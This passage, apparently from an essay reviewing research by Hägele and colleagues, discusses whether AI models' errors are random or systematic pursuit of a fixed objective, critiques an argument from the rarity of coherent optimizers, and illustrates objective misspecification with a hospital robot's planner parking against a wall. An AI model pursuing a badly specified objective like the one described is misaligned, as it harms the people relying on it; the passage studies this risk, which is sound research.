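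They ran most of their other tests on language models from 2025, which had no built-in objective. The models' errors became more random the longer they reasoned or acted. In one family of models, larger versions were less error-incoherent on easy questions but slightly more so on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers argue that we should expect this because only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave would optimize one fixed objective. That argument is weaker than the experiments. Systems that do arithmetic exactly right are just as rare among all possible systems, yet engineers build them all the time because they don't pick designs at random, and a policy that copies a planner isn't picked at random either.

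Hägele and colleagues also expect variance and the system's departures from its training objective to go to zero as models improve. If designers specified that objective badly, their mistake would then account for most of the error. For example, if a badly chosen objective makes the hospital robot's planner park against the nearest wall, a policy that imitates the planner perfectly will also park there every time.
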